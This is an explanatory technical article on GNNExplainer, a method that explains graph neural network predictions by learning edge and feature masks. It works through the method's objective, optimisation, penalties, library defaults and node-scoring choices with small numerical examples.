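# GNNExplainer: how it scores the nodes and edges behind a graph neural network's prediction, and what those scores can be used for

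## Graph neural networks and the question GNNExplainer answers

GNNExplainer explains individual predictions of a graph neural network (GNN), a neural network whose input is a graph. Given a trained network and one of its predictions, it returns a small part of the input graph and a few input features on which the prediction most depends. It does this by learning a weight between 0 and 1 for each edge and each feature. People then use these weights to rank edges or nodes. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, presented it as the first general method of this kind, and researchers routinely compare later explanation methods with it.

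A graph is a set of nodes with edges connecting some of them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are references. Each node usually has a list of numbers called its features. An atom's features might be all zeros except for a 1 in the position that stands for its element.

### Message passing

A GNN computes in rounds, one per layer. In every round each node replaces its current list of numbers, its representation, with a new one, in three steps:

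- **Message.** For each edge, the network computes a message from the representations of the two nodes at its ends (and from the type of edge, if there are several types).
- **Aggregate.** Each node combines the messages from its neighbours into one, with an operation such as a sum or a mean that does not depend on their order.
- **Update.** The network combines that result with the node's own previous representation, usually through a non-linear function, to give the new one.

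Training sets the parameters inside these steps. GNNExplainer leaves them fixed, and it applies to any network that fits the three-step scheme.

In a small example, three nodes are connected in a row, A–B–C, and have one feature each, with values 1, 2 and 4. The message is the sender's number, the aggregation is a sum, and the update adds that sum to the node's own number. Real networks also multiply by learned weights, but information flows the same way.

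| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| After round 1 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| After round 2 | 10 | 16 | 13 |

In round 1, B receives 1 from A and 4 from C and adds them to its own 2, which makes 7. A's only neighbour is B, so A goes from 1 to 3. If C's feature is 5 instead of 4, A still holds 3 after one round, because nothing from C has reached it. After two rounds A holds 11 instead of 10, because C's extra unit has reached it through B.

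A one-layer network therefore cannot use C to make a prediction about A, but a two-layer network can. In general, a network with L layers uses nodes at most L steps away. Ying and colleagues call the part of the graph that feeds a prediction its computation graph. This graph and its features determine the prediction, so a search for an explanation can ignore everything else. In their experiments, the computation graph of a single node had fewer than 100 nodes.

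The L-step rule mostly holds, with small exceptions at the boundary. An edge between two nodes that both lie exactly L steps away has no effect, because a message along it would need one more round than the network has. However, the widely used graph convolutional network (GCN) scales each message by how many neighbours the sender and receiver have, so an edge just beyond the boundary can slightly affect the prediction by changing that count.

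An edge can also carry information more than once. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, define the computation graph in unrolled form, with a separate copy of each node for each round and edges running only from one round to the next. In the two-round example, the edge A–B contributes to A's final value three times: B to A in round 1, A to B in round 1, and B to A in round 2. The edge B–C contributes once. GNNExplainer gives each edge of the original graph a single weight that covers all its uses.

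### Predictions about nodes, links and whole graphs

How the network uses the final representations depends on the task. In node classification, it assigns a label to each node, such as the subject of a paper in a citation network. The computation graph for each prediction is the neighbourhood of the node being labelled.

In link prediction, the network estimates whether an edge should exist between two nodes, such as a future friendship between two people. Because the prediction depends on both nodes, GNNExplainer learns a separate mask (a set of weights) for each.

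In graph classification, the network gives one label to an entire graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. It first pools the final representations of all nodes, for instance by adding them up (10 + 16 + 13 = 39 in the example). The computation graph is the union of all the nodes' computation graphs, which is normally the whole input, so the L-step rule no longer narrows the search. Explanations for a single node tend to be connected, because an edge with no path to that node cannot affect the prediction. An explanation for a whole graph can have several separate pieces, since two distant groups of atoms in a molecule can both contribute to the pooled result. Where a connected explanation makes more sense, as with a chemical group, Ying and colleagues suggest keeping the largest connected piece.

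### The question

GNNExplainer is designed to identify the edges, nodes and features that a trained graph neural network relied on for a given prediction. In Ying and colleagues' example, a network predicts that a person will take up basketball, and the explanation is a cluster of friends who enjoy ball games. The explanation describes what the network relied on, but the network may still be wrong about the person. Ying and colleagues suggest using the method to find systematic mistakes before a model is deployed, since an explanation can reveal that the model relies on irrelevant evidence.

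In the three-node example, deleting each edge in turn shows which matters more to A. Deleting B–C lowers A's final value from 10 to 6, while deleting A–B lowers it to 1, so A's result depends more on A–B. Testing every subset of edges is impractical on larger graphs, because a graph with 31 edges, about the size of a typical molecule in the test data, has more than two billion subsets. Deleting one edge at a time takes little computation but can give misleading results. Ying and colleagues give the example of an edge that matters only when another path exists to close a cycle with it. Adding up the effects of individual edges does not recover the contribution of that combination.

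### Why attention and gradients seemed inadequate in 2019

Two sources of edge scores that need less computation already existed. One is attention. Some GNNs, such as the graph attention network (GAT), compute an attention weight for each edge, which scales a neighbour's message before aggregation. Ying and colleagues objected to treating these weights as importance scores because they are the same for every prediction, while an edge may be essential for labelling one node and useless for another. In the example, the message from C to B would have the same attention weight in a given round whether the prediction concerned A, B or C. It is also unclear which round's weight to use, and Ying and colleagues averaged the weights over all rounds when they compared attention with GNNExplainer. GNNs without attention have no such weights.

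Later work has weakened the main objection. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, traced the fault to averaging attention weights across layers. Their method follows every route from an edge to the target node, multiplies the edge's attention weight by the weights further along the route, and adds up the results, so the score depends on which node is the target. In their worked case, an edge into the target node has weight 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, and the target's weight on itself in the second layer is also 0.25. The edge's score is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475, compared with 0.575 under a plain average. On a synthetic test with a known answer, described below, the method raised the ability of a GAT's attention weights to separate the right edges from the others from 0.80 to 0.96, where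 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method still applies only to networks with attention.

The other source that takes little computation is the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if an edge's weight moved slightly from its value of 1. Ying and colleagues argued that gradients suit graphs badly because an edge is either there or not, and a gradient describes only small changes. The gradient can be very large over a narrow range of weights and tiny everywhere else.

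In the three-node example, the gradient for edge A–B is small even though deleting the edge reverses the prediction. If the edge has weight w, A's value after two rounds is 1 + 8w + w², which is 10 at w = 1 and 1 at w = 0. Suppose the network subtracts 4 and applies the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, to get a probability. The probability is 0.998 with the edge and 0.047 without it, but the gradient at w = 1 is only about 0.025. The gradient rises to about 2.2 near w = 0.36, a weight that no actual edge has.

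A small gradient matters less when the aim is only to rank edges. The gradient for B–C in the same calculation is about 0.010, so A–B still correctly ranks higher. Saturation in the final step shrinks the gradients of all edges by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. Saturation inside the network can do more harm because it affects only some routes.

Evidence since 2019 suggests that the dismissal of gradients was too strong. He and colleagues point to comparisons in which simple gradient scores were a consistently strong baseline, often ahead of more elaborate methods. They also proved a link between the two approaches. If raising an edge's weight pushes the output in the same direction throughout the range from 0 to 1, then GNNExplainer's objective without its penalty terms is optimised by a weight of 1 when that direction favours the prediction and 0 when it does not. Both edges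 in the example meet this condition. However, gradient scores are not reliable for every method. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) tested them on eight graph-learning methods and eight node-classification datasets. Removing the 10% of edges with the highest scores consistently beat removing random edges for only a few of the methods.

### The test data

To check an explanation, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. Ying and colleagues built such cases by planting small patterns in a larger graph, letting the patterns determine the labels, and counting the patterns' edges as the correct explanation. The node counts below come from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* by Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), who rebuilt the same four datasets to test a rival method, PGExplainer.

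| Dataset | Base graph | Planted pattern | Nodes | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | random graph of 300 nodes | five-node "house" | 700 | 4 |
| BA-Community | two BA-Shapes graphs | five-node "house" | 1,400 | 8 |
| Tree-Cycles | binary tree | six-node cycle | 871 | 2 |
| Tree-Grid | binary tree | 3-by-3 grid | 1,231 | 2 |

"BA" stands for Barabási–Albert, a method for generating random graphs in which well-connected nodes attract more new edges. BA-Shapes has 80 houses, plus some random edges as noise, and a node's class is its place in a house (top, middle or bottom) or outside one. BA-Community has two such graphs, gives its nodes random features, and makes a node's class also depend on which graph it belongs to. Both papers describe Tree-Cycles as having 80 cycles, but its 871 nodes fit a tree of 511 nodes plus 60 cycles; 80 cycles would make 991 nodes. The Tree-Grid node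 count does match 80 grids. All four datasets rely on the assumption that a network that predicts the labels correctly uses the whole pattern, but it may need only part of it.

The main real-world test set is Mutagenicity, which contains 4,337 molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. Of these, 2,401 are mutagenic and 1,936 are not, by the count in *GCFX* (2026). The average molecule has about 30 atoms and 31 bonds. Researchers usually treat the nitro group (NO2) and the amino group (NH2) as the correct explanation for a mutagenic molecule.

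Ying and colleagues called this dataset MUTAG, which is properly the name of a different, much smaller one. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, note that the two are "frequently conflated". They trace the 4,337 molecules to a 2005 paper by Kazius, McGuire and Bursi, and the 188 molecules of MUTAG to a 1991 paper by Debnath and colleagues. Luo and colleagues followed the 2019 paper in calling the larger dataset MUTAG, and *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) did the same. Size is the quickest way to tell which dataset a paper used, since MUTAG molecules average about 18 atoms, according to the statistics in *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025).

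The mix-up matters because an explanation that highlights NO2 means something different in the 188-molecule set than in Mutagenicity. All 188 molecules are nitro compounds, so the presence of a nitro group cannot separate the set's two classes.

Researchers disagree about the answer key even for the larger set. Ying and colleagues counted GNNExplainer as successful when it picked out a carbon ring along with the NO2 and NH2 groups. Luo and colleagues left carbon rings out of the key because they occur in both mutagenic and harmless molecules. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) also drops NH2, on the grounds that it needs activation by liver enzymes to reach full potency and the dataset excludes studies with that step. Some researchers also remove molecules from the dataset. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025)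 keeps only 1,768 of the 4,337, those whose labels match the presence or absence of known toxic groups.

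## How GNNExplainer learns its masks

GNNExplainer learns its edge weights by optimisation. It runs the trained network with each message scaled by the weight of its edge, and adjusts the weights in small steps to give the label being explained a high probability with as little total edge weight as possible. Ying and colleagues derived the procedure from information theory, but their derivation reverses one inequality and starts from an objective that can favour the wrong label.

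A very small example makes the steps easy to check. Node v receives messages along three edges, a, b and c, with weights m_a, m_b and m_c between 0 and 1. The network's probability that v has the label "yes" is

p = sigmoid(3m_a + 0m_b − 1m_c)

Edge a counts towards "yes", edge b has no effect, and edge c counts against "yes". With all three edges at full weight, p = sigmoid(2) = 0.88, so the network predicts "yes".

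### From mutual information to conditional entropy

Ying and colleagues look for the subgraph G_S of the computation graph, with its features X_S, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction Y. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H. For two labels with probabilities p and 1 − p,

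H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is 0 when the network is certain and 0.69 when the two labels are equally likely. The objective is

maximise mutual information = H(Y) − H(Y | G_S, X_S)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone chooses a subgraph. It depends only on the trained network, so it is the same number for every candidate subgraph. The difference is therefore largest where the subtracted term is smallest, and maximising the mutual information is the same as minimising the conditional entropy

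H(Y | G_S, X_S) = −E[ln P(Y | G_S, X_S)]

Here P is the probability that the trained network assigns to a label when its input is only the subgraph, and E is the average over labels, weighted by the same probabilities. In the example, the entropy of the network's prediction is 0.37 with all three edges and 0.19 with edge a alone, so edge a alone is the better explanation by this measure.

The formula above is only loosely "mutual information". Strictly, mutual information averages over all the subgraphs that could occur, while the formula contains one particular subgraph. This doesn't change which subgraph maximizes the formula, since H(Y) drops out.

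Without a limit on size, the whole computation graph would often be an acceptable answer. Ying and colleagues therefore limit the subgraph's size to K_M, which they describe as a number of nodes in one sentence and as a number of edges in the next. The two counts differ for the planted patterns in their test data, since a five-node house has six edges and a 3-by-3 grid has nine nodes and twelve edges.

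### From yes-or-no edges to fractions

Trying every subgraph is impractical, so Ying and colleagues let each edge have a weight between 0 and 1 instead of being present or absent. The weights can weaken existing edges but cannot add new ones. To connect these fractions with the original question, they treat the subgraph as random. An edge with weight 0.7 is then an edge that is present with probability 0.7, and the quantity to minimise becomes the average entropy over all the subgraphs that the weights could generate:

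minimise E[H(Y | G_S, X_S)]

Calculating that average would mean running the network on a great many sampled subgraphs. Ying and colleagues replace it with the entropy on a single average graph, in which every edge is present at its fractional weight:

minimise H(Y | E[G_S], X_S)

The GNNExplainer paper justifies the replacement with Jensen's inequality, assuming the function is convex, and calls the new quantity an upper bound on the original. But for a convex function f, Jensen's inequality is f(E[x]) ≤ E[f(x)], so the new quantity, f(E[x]), is a lower bound. Reducing an upper bound limits how high the original can be, but a lower bound can fall while the original stays high.

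The example illustrates this with the loss −ln p, which is convex in the weights. Suppose that b and c are absent and a is present with probability 0.5. The loss is 0.69 without a and 0.05 with it, an average of 0.37. With a at a fixed weight of 0.5, p is sigmoid(1.5) = 0.82 and the loss is 0.20, so the fractional graph has a lower loss than the average of the two real graphs it stands for.

Entropy is not convex in this example, and the comparison is reversed, with an average of 0.44 over the two real graphs and 0.48 for the fractional graph. For neural networks in general, the comparison could go either way. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the convexity assumption fails in practice, but they defend the replacement because minimising the new quantity with suitable penalties often led to good explanations in their experiments. The relaxation is therefore a heuristic, and correcting the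 inequality would not change the algorithm.

GNNExplainer also treats each edge as present or absent independently of the others, which is called a mean-field approximation. The probability of a subgraph is then a product with one factor per edge. The paper's formula multiplies the weights of all the edges, but a full version would use the weight m for each edge in the subgraph and 1 − m for each edge left out.

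Treating edges as independent rules out some distributions. If two edges matter only as a pair, the natural distribution is "both or neither", each half the time. Two independent edges with probability 0.5 are both present only a quarter of the time, and exactly one of them is present half the time. But after the replacement above, the loss depends only on the average graph, which is the same for both distributions, with each edge at 0.5. The independence assumption therefore has no further effect on the weights. An edge weight from GNNExplainer is the strength at which the network received that edge's messages.

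The last step keeps the weights between 0 and 1 during optimisation. Each edge has an unbounded number, its mask logit, which the sigmoid function turns into a weight. If A is the computation graph's adjacency matrix (a table with a 1 for each edge and 0 elsewhere) and M is the matrix of logits, the network runs on A ⊙ sigmoid(M), where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. PyTorch Geometric (PyG), a widely used GNN library, represents an undirected edge as two directed ones, each with its own weight. DIG, a library with its own version of GNNExplainer, can make the two weights equal, but this option is off by default.

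### Fixing the label

Minimising the conditional entropy doesn't always maximise the probability of the predicted label, although Ying and colleagues write that in effect it does. Entropy is low whenever the network is confident, whichever label it is confident in. Suppose two edges each add 3 to the sum inside the sigmoid, a third subtracts 5, and the explanation can keep only one edge. The full graph gives sigmoid(1) = 0.73, so the prediction is "yes". Keeping either of the first two edges gives sigmoid(3) = 0.95, but keeping the third gives sigmoid(−5) = 0.007, which has lower entropy. Minimising entropy therefore selects the third edge, which makes the network predict "no".

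| Edge kept | Probability of "yes" | Entropy | −ln p for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| either edge that adds 3 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| the edge that subtracts 5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 5.01 |

Minimizing entropy selects the edge that subtracts 5. That edge alone makes the network almost certain of "no", so it is useless for explaining a "yes".

The version that Ying and colleagues actually optimise avoids this problem. It replaces the entropy with the cross-entropy for one chosen label y:

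minimise −ln P(Y = y | A ⊙ sigmoid(M), X_c)

where X_c stands for the features of the computation graph. Only a high probability for y makes this loss small, so in the table it favours an edge that adds 3.

What the mask explains depends on the label y. If y is the network's own predicted label, the mask indicates why the network made that prediction. If y is another label, such as the true label of a misclassified node, the mask indicates which parts of the graph would move the prediction towards that label. DIG learns a separate mask for every possible label unless the user names one.

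Even with the cross-entropy loss, the masked graph does not have to reproduce the original probability. In the three-edge example, the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.88 on the full graph and 0.95 when only edge a remains, so the loss is lower with edge a alone. The optimisation therefore removes edge c, even though c did affect the prediction by lowering the network's confidence.

### Working the three-edge example

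All three logits start at 0, so all three weights are 0.5. The probability of "yes" is sigmoid(1.5 − 0.5) = sigmoid(1) = 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31.

The gradient of the loss with respect to an edge's logit is the product of three numbers: −(1 − p), which is −0.27; the edge's coefficient in the sum, which is 3, 0 or −1; and m(1 − m), the slope of the sigmoid at weight m, which is 0.25.

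| Edge | Calculation | Gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| a | −0.27 × 3 × 0.25 | −0.20 |
| b | −0.27 × 0 × 0.25 | 0 |
| c | −0.27 × (−1) × 0.25 | +0.07 |

Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so a's weight rises and c's falls. If the target label were "no", the gradients would be +0.55 for a and −0.18 for c, so a's weight would fall and c's would rise.

GNNExplainer updates its masks with Adam, a standard optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size. A parameter whose gradient keeps the same sign therefore moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, regardless of the gradient's size. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step takes a's logit to 0.01 and c's to −0.01, even though a's gradient is three times as large.

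Because of this feature, Adam lowers b's logit by 0.01 per step even though b's gradient is small. That gradient comes from a small penalty on the total weight of the edges, which the loss usually includes. At 0.005 per unit of weight, the penalty gives b a gradient of 0.005 × 0.25 = 0.00125, about 1/160 the size of a's. If every step were a full 0.01, the logits after 100 steps would be 1, −1 and −1, and the weights would be 0.73 for a, 0.27 for b and 0.27 for c.

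The actual run ends near these figures. As the network becomes more confident, the gradients shrink, and so, a little, do Adam's steps. With the cross-entropy loss and the size penalty alone, the weights end at about 0.70, 0.28 and 0.30. Edge b, which does nothing, and edge c, which counts against the prediction, finish with almost the same weight.

Without any penalty, b's weight would stay at 0.5 because nothing would move it. The example also fits He and colleagues' result about GNNExplainer's objective without penalty terms. The loss falls steadily as a's weight rises and c's falls, so the best weights are 1 for a and 0 for c. A hundred steps of 0.01 are too few to reach those values, so the weights people read off come from an unfinished optimisation.

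Starting edges at half strength has an advantage over measuring gradients on the full graph when two edges are substitutes. Suppose either of two edges, x and y, is enough for the prediction, and the sum inside the sigmoid is 4(m_x + m_y − m_x m_y) − 2. This sum is 2 on the full graph and stays at 2 if either edge is deleted. The gradient for each edge at full weight is 0, so deletion and gradients both give x and y a score of zero. At half weight, the gradient of the loss with respect to each edge's logit is −0.13, so gradient descent raises both weights.

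### The feature mask

GNNExplainer learns a feature mask at the same time as the edge mask. The basic feature mask, F, has one weight per feature, shared by all nodes, so it can show that "is nitrogen" matters in a molecule but not at which atom. Libraries also offer node masks, with one weight per node.

The simplest way to apply the feature mask F is to multiply each feature by its weight. Lowering the weight of a feature that matters reduces the predicted probability, while lowering the weight of an irrelevant feature changes little. This method fails when a feature matters but has a value at or near 0, because multiplying it by a weight barely changes it. For example, an atom that is not nitrogen has a 0 in the nitrogen position, and the network may rely on that 0.

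Ying and colleagues therefore replace a masked feature with a random value instead of shrinking it:

X = Z + (X_S − Z) ⊙ F

Z is a value drawn at random from those the feature takes among the nodes of the explanation. With a weight of 1 the node keeps its own value, and with a weight of 0 it receives the random one. If the true value is 0, the random value is 1 and the weight is 0.75, the network receives 1 + (0 − 1) × 0.75 = 0.25. Masking a feature can now change the input even where the true value is 0, so the optimisation can take into account any effect on the prediction. This does not work for a feature that is 0 at every node of the explanation, because every random draw is also 0. A second limit, K_F, caps the sum of the feature weights, and Ying and colleagues set it to 5 in all their experiments.

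PyG multiplies features by their weights and does not randomly replace any values. If a feature is 0 at every node, the gradient of its weight is exactly 0, and PyG reports the weight as 0. A PyG feature mask therefore cannot show that a prediction depended on a feature being absent from the whole graph. DIG leaves the feature mask off by default, and its documentation marks the option as "Not recommended".

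### Size and entropy penalties

The cross-entropy loss does not penalize keeping irrelevant edges or giving edges intermediate weights, so GNNExplainer adds two kinds of penalty to discourage both.

The size penalty adds the sum of the edge weights, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the loss. With a coefficient of 0.005, a hundred edges at full weight add 0.5. Keeping an edge at full weight therefore reduces the total loss only if the edge lowers the cross-entropy by more than 0.005. In the example, removing edge a when it is the only edge left raises the cross-entropy from 0.05 to 0.69, which is far more than 0.005. So the size penalty mainly removes edges that contribute almost nothing.

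The entropy penalty applies the formula for H to each weight separately, with the weight in place of the probability. It is 0.69 for a weight of 0.5, 0.33 for 0.1 and 0.06 for 0.01, so it penalizes intermediate weights more than extreme ones. Minimizing it lowers weights below 0.5 and raises weights above 0.5, even when a weight is on that side only because of its random starting value. At exactly 0.5, the penalty's gradient is zero.

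The balance between the size and entropy penalties depends on the number of edges, because PyG sums the size penalty over edges but averages the entropy penalty. With 200 edges, each edge's share of the entropy coefficient is 1/200 = 0.005, the same as its size coefficient. With 20 edges, the share is 0.05, ten times as much. Settings that work on small molecules can therefore behave differently on the neighbourhood of a well-connected node. PyG's documentation suggests adjusting the size coefficient to the average number of neighbours.

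Ying and colleagues also use a penalty based on the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records how nodes are connected, but they don't give the penalty's formula. Such penalties usually discourage large differences between neighbouring nodes. Ying and colleagues write that users can add further penalty terms to build in knowledge of a particular field.

PyG also checks for irrelevant edges in the first step, when it leaves out all penalties and records which edges have a gradient of exactly 0. It then excludes those edges from the penalties and returns their weights as 0. The code is in Debian's *base.py*, a copy of a file from PyG 2.7.0. With PyG's default penalties and logits that start at 0, the three-edge example ends at about 0.73 for a, exactly 0 for b and about 0.25 for c, so the rule separates b from c, which the plain version could not do.

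PyG can also wrongly return 0 for an edge that matters in the real graph, because many networks use units that output 0 for any negative input. If all the units that an edge's message feeds into are off when the message is at half strength but on at full strength, the edge's first gradient is 0, so PyG scores the edge 0.

### From weights to a subgraph

At the end of the optimisation every edge has a fractional weight, and someone still has to decide which edges make up the explanation. For a prediction about a node, Ying and colleagues proceed as follows:

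1. Remove all edges whose weight is below a threshold.
2. Keep only the connected piece that contains the node being explained.
3. Choose the highest threshold at which this piece still has at least size K_M.

For a prediction about a whole graph, step 2 keeps the largest connected piece, because the correct answers in the test data are all connected. Edges with equal weights stay or go together.

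K_M began as an upper limit on the size of the subgraph, but in this procedure it is a lower limit. Suppose K_M is 2, and node v has an edge to z with weight 0.8 and an edge to x with weight 0.4, while x has an edge to y with weight 0.9. At a threshold of 0.9, only the edge between x and y remains, and it isn't connected to v. At 0.8, v is connected only to z, which gives two nodes but one edge. If K_M is a number of nodes, the procedure stops here, and the explanation leaves out the edge with the highest weight. If K_M is a number of edges, the threshold has to drop to 0.4, and the explanation includes all three edges, even the one between v and x, which the optimisation pushed below 0.5.

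Ying and colleagues set K_M to the size of the planted pattern on the synthetic datasets and to 10 on real data. Someone with an unfamiliar graph doesn't know the right size in advance, but the notebooks in the released GNNExplainer code let users vary the threshold by hand.

GNNExplainer does not run the network on the extracted subgraph to confirm the prediction. The optimisation uses fractional edge weights, but extraction either keeps an edge at full weight or deletes it. In the three-edge example, this raises the probability of "yes" from 0.86 at the final fractional weights (0.70, 0.28 and 0.30) to 0.95 with only edge a left. In a larger network, extraction could raise or lower the probability.

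By default, PyG returns the fractional weights uncut, but users can choose to apply a fixed cutoff or keep only the k highest-weighted items. DIG returns the fractional weights and a reduced version that drops 70% of the edges by default.

### Explanations for a whole class

A mask explains one prediction. To describe what a network looks for in a whole class, Ying and colleagues combine several explanations into a prototype. They start with a reference node, the one whose final representation is closest to the average of the class. They then match the explanation subgraph of each other node to that of the reference node. For this they learn a matrix P that assigns the nodes of one subgraph to the nodes of the other, and they minimise

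|PᵀA_vP − A*| + |PᵀX_v − X*|

where A_v and X_v are the edges and features of the subgraph being matched, and A* and X* are those of the reference. The expression is small when the two subgraphs have the same connections and the same features after matching. Finally, they take the median of each edge's weight over all the matched subgraphs. An edge with weight 0.9 in six explanations out of ten and 0 in the other four has a median of 0.9, so a few odd cases don't erase it.

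Ying and colleagues built each class's prototype from ten explanations. For the mutagenic molecules, the prototype showed the NO2 group more clearly than a single explanation did. They present this as an illustration, do not score it, and note that more research is needed. Matching the explanations is the hard part, because finding the largest structure that several graphs share is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known for all cases. It is manageable here only because the explanation subgraphs are small.

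### Settings in the paper and in the libraries

People who run GNNExplainer today mostly use a library, and the libraries' default settings differ from those in the 2019 paper.

| Setting | Ying and colleagues | PyG | DIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation steps | 100 to 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Adam learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Edge size penalty | 0.005 | 0.005 × sum of weights | 0.001 × sum of weights |
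| Edge entropy penalty | yes, coefficient not stated | 1.0 × mean | 0.001 × mean |
| Feature penalties | 0.1 | size 1.0 × mean, entropy 0.1 × mean | size 1.0 × sum, entropy 0.1 × mean (only with the feature mask on) |
| Laplacian penalty | 0.5 | none | none |
| Masked features | random replacement | multiplied by weight | multiplied by weight (only with the feature mask on) |

DGL, another large library for GNNs, has the same default penalties as PyG.

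The PyG column comes from source code older than version 2.7, which extended GNNExplainer to graphs with several types of nodes and edges. The documentation for 2.7, PyG's *torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.GNNExplainer*, still lists 100 steps and a learning rate of 0.01, and the release notes for PyG 2.8 mention no change to the method. The documentation also repeats the old confusion between nodes and edges. It describes the size coefficient as multiplying the number of nodes in the explanation, but in the code the coefficient multiplies the sum of the edge weights.

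The learning rate has the largest visible effect. Adam moves a logit by about the learning rate per step, so 300 steps at 0.001 move it by about 0.3. With the paper's stated settings and logits that start at 0, the weights in the three-edge example would end near 0.57, 0.43 and 0.43. Edge a would still rank highest. Ying and colleagues' extraction procedure would find it because the procedure adapts the threshold to the weights, but a fixed cutoff of 0.7 would discard every edge.

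PyG's defaults allow a logit to move by about 1, so most weights end between 0.2 and 0.8 unless the rule for zero gradients applies. PyG's tutorial, *explain.rst*, runs 200 steps, which spreads the weights further. With the same network and graph, a weight of 0.6 can be among the highest in one run and unremarkable in another. Only the order of the weights within a run is comparable across settings, and even the order can change with the penalties. In the example, b ranks just below c with the size penalty alone, but the margin of 0.02 comes from how Adam scales its steps, not from the network.

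## How a node gets its score

In the 2019 paper, Ying and colleagues learn masks for edges and features but no weights for individual nodes. Ranking nodes therefore requires either converting these masks into node scores or learning a different kind of mask, and the choice can move a node from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

The 2019 GNNExplainer paper has no node scores, but PyG's version of the method can learn them. Later papers differ on whether GNNExplainer scores nodes. *Illuminati* (He, Ji and Huang, 2023), which presents a method for explaining GNNs in computer security, lists it as giving no node scores, while *Dual Explanations via Subgraph Matching for Malware Detection* (2025) describes it as a method that scores nodes.

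### Routes from a mask to a score

The simplest method counts a node as important if it belongs to the explanation subgraph. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) describes the usual rule for choosing that subgraph, keeping the k edges with the highest weights and the nodes they connect. Each node therefore gets a yes or a no, which *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls a hard mask, as opposed to a soft mask with values in between.

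Scoring nodes by membership in the explanation can miss a node that matters. He, Ji and Huang describe a short program that frees the same memory twice, on lines 9 and 12. The graph has a node for each statement, and a correct explanation should include both lines. GNNExplainer gave high weights to the edges 4–9 and 5–9 but to none of the edges at node 12, so the explanation left out the second free.

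A node's score can also be the sum, mean or maximum of the weights of all its edges. In PyG, each undirected edge has two weights, one per direction, so the user must also choose which to count. In *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues (2023) made this choice for PGExplainer, a rival method that also produces only edge weights. They gave each edge's weight to the node that sends the message, reasoning that an edge matters because of the information its sender supplies.

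Edge direction affects a node's score even in a one-layer network, where only edges into the node being explained can affect its prediction. Suppose the edge from a neighbour to that node has weight 0.73. PyG returns 0 for the reverse edge, so the neighbour scores 0.73 if only its outgoing edge counts and 0.37 if the two are averaged.

The remaining routes use PyG's node masks, which come in three types:

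| PyG's name | Weights learned | Node score |
|---|---|---|
| `object` | one per node | the weight itself |
| `common_attributes` | one per feature, shared by all nodes | none |
| `attributes` | one per feature of each node | the sum across the node's features |

The `common_attributes` type corresponds to the feature mask of the 2019 paper. PyG's current tutorial, *Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, uses the `attributes` type with an edge mask. PyG's *torch_geometric.explain* documentation lists the same three types for edges, but the GNNExplainer code accepts only one weight per edge. DGL has an edge mask and a shared feature mask but no node mask, so its users have to derive node scores from edges.

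### The same graph ranked by each route

Suppose a three-layer network makes a prediction about node T, and T's neighbourhood has five other nodes, H, P, Q, R and S. The edge weights are illustrative:

| Edge | T–P | T–H | H–Q | H–R | H–S | Q–R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each node feature is a word, marked 1 if present and 0 if absent. H has no words. In the node-by-feature mask, P's one word has weight 0.73, Q's two words have 0.71 and 0.27, R's two have 0.27 and 0.29, and S's six have 0.24, 0.26, 0.27, 0.27, 0.28 and 0.30. The ranking leaves out T, as in Llorente and colleagues' work, because the aim is to compare T's neighbours.

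| Node | Sum of edges | Mean of edges | Maximum edge | One weight per node | Node-by-feature sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1.4 (1st) | 0.35 (4th) | 0.5 (4th) | 0 (5th) | 0 (5th) |
| P | 0.7 (4th) | 0.70 (1st) | 0.7 (3rd) | 0.73 (1st) | 0.73 (3rd) |
| Q | 1.2 (2nd) | 0.60 (2nd) | 0.8 (tied 1st) | 0.70 (2nd) | 0.98 (2nd) |
| R | 1.1 (3rd) | 0.55 (3rd) | 0.8 (tied 1st) | 0.29 (3rd) | 0.56 (4th) |
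| S | 0.2 (5th) | 0.20 (5th) | 0.2 (5th) | 0.26 (4th) | 1.62 (1st) |

Every node ranks first, or ties for first, under at least one scoring method. H ranks first by sum because it has four edges, although none has a weight above 0.5. Similarly, a node with ten edges of weight 0.3 scores 3.0 by sum, higher than the 1.8 for a node with two edges of weight 0.9.

The mean removes this advantage but gives one to nodes with few edges. A node with a single edge of weight 0.7 scores higher than a node with one edge of 0.9 and nine of 0.3, whose mean is 0.36. The maximum ignores the number of edges, but it always produces a tie for the highest score, because both nodes on the highest-weighted edge get that edge's weight.

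Summing across features also introduces a bias, which in a citation network favours papers with long word lists. S ranks first because it has six words, even though none of them has a weight above 0.30.

Which nodes are included also depends on the rule for selecting edges. Keeping the two highest-weighted edges selects Q–R and T–P, which includes P, Q and R but not H. Ying and colleagues keep only the connected piece that contains T. With a minimum size of three nodes, their procedure stops at a threshold of 0.5 and selects T, P and H. Both rules include P and exclude S, but they give different results for Q, R and H.

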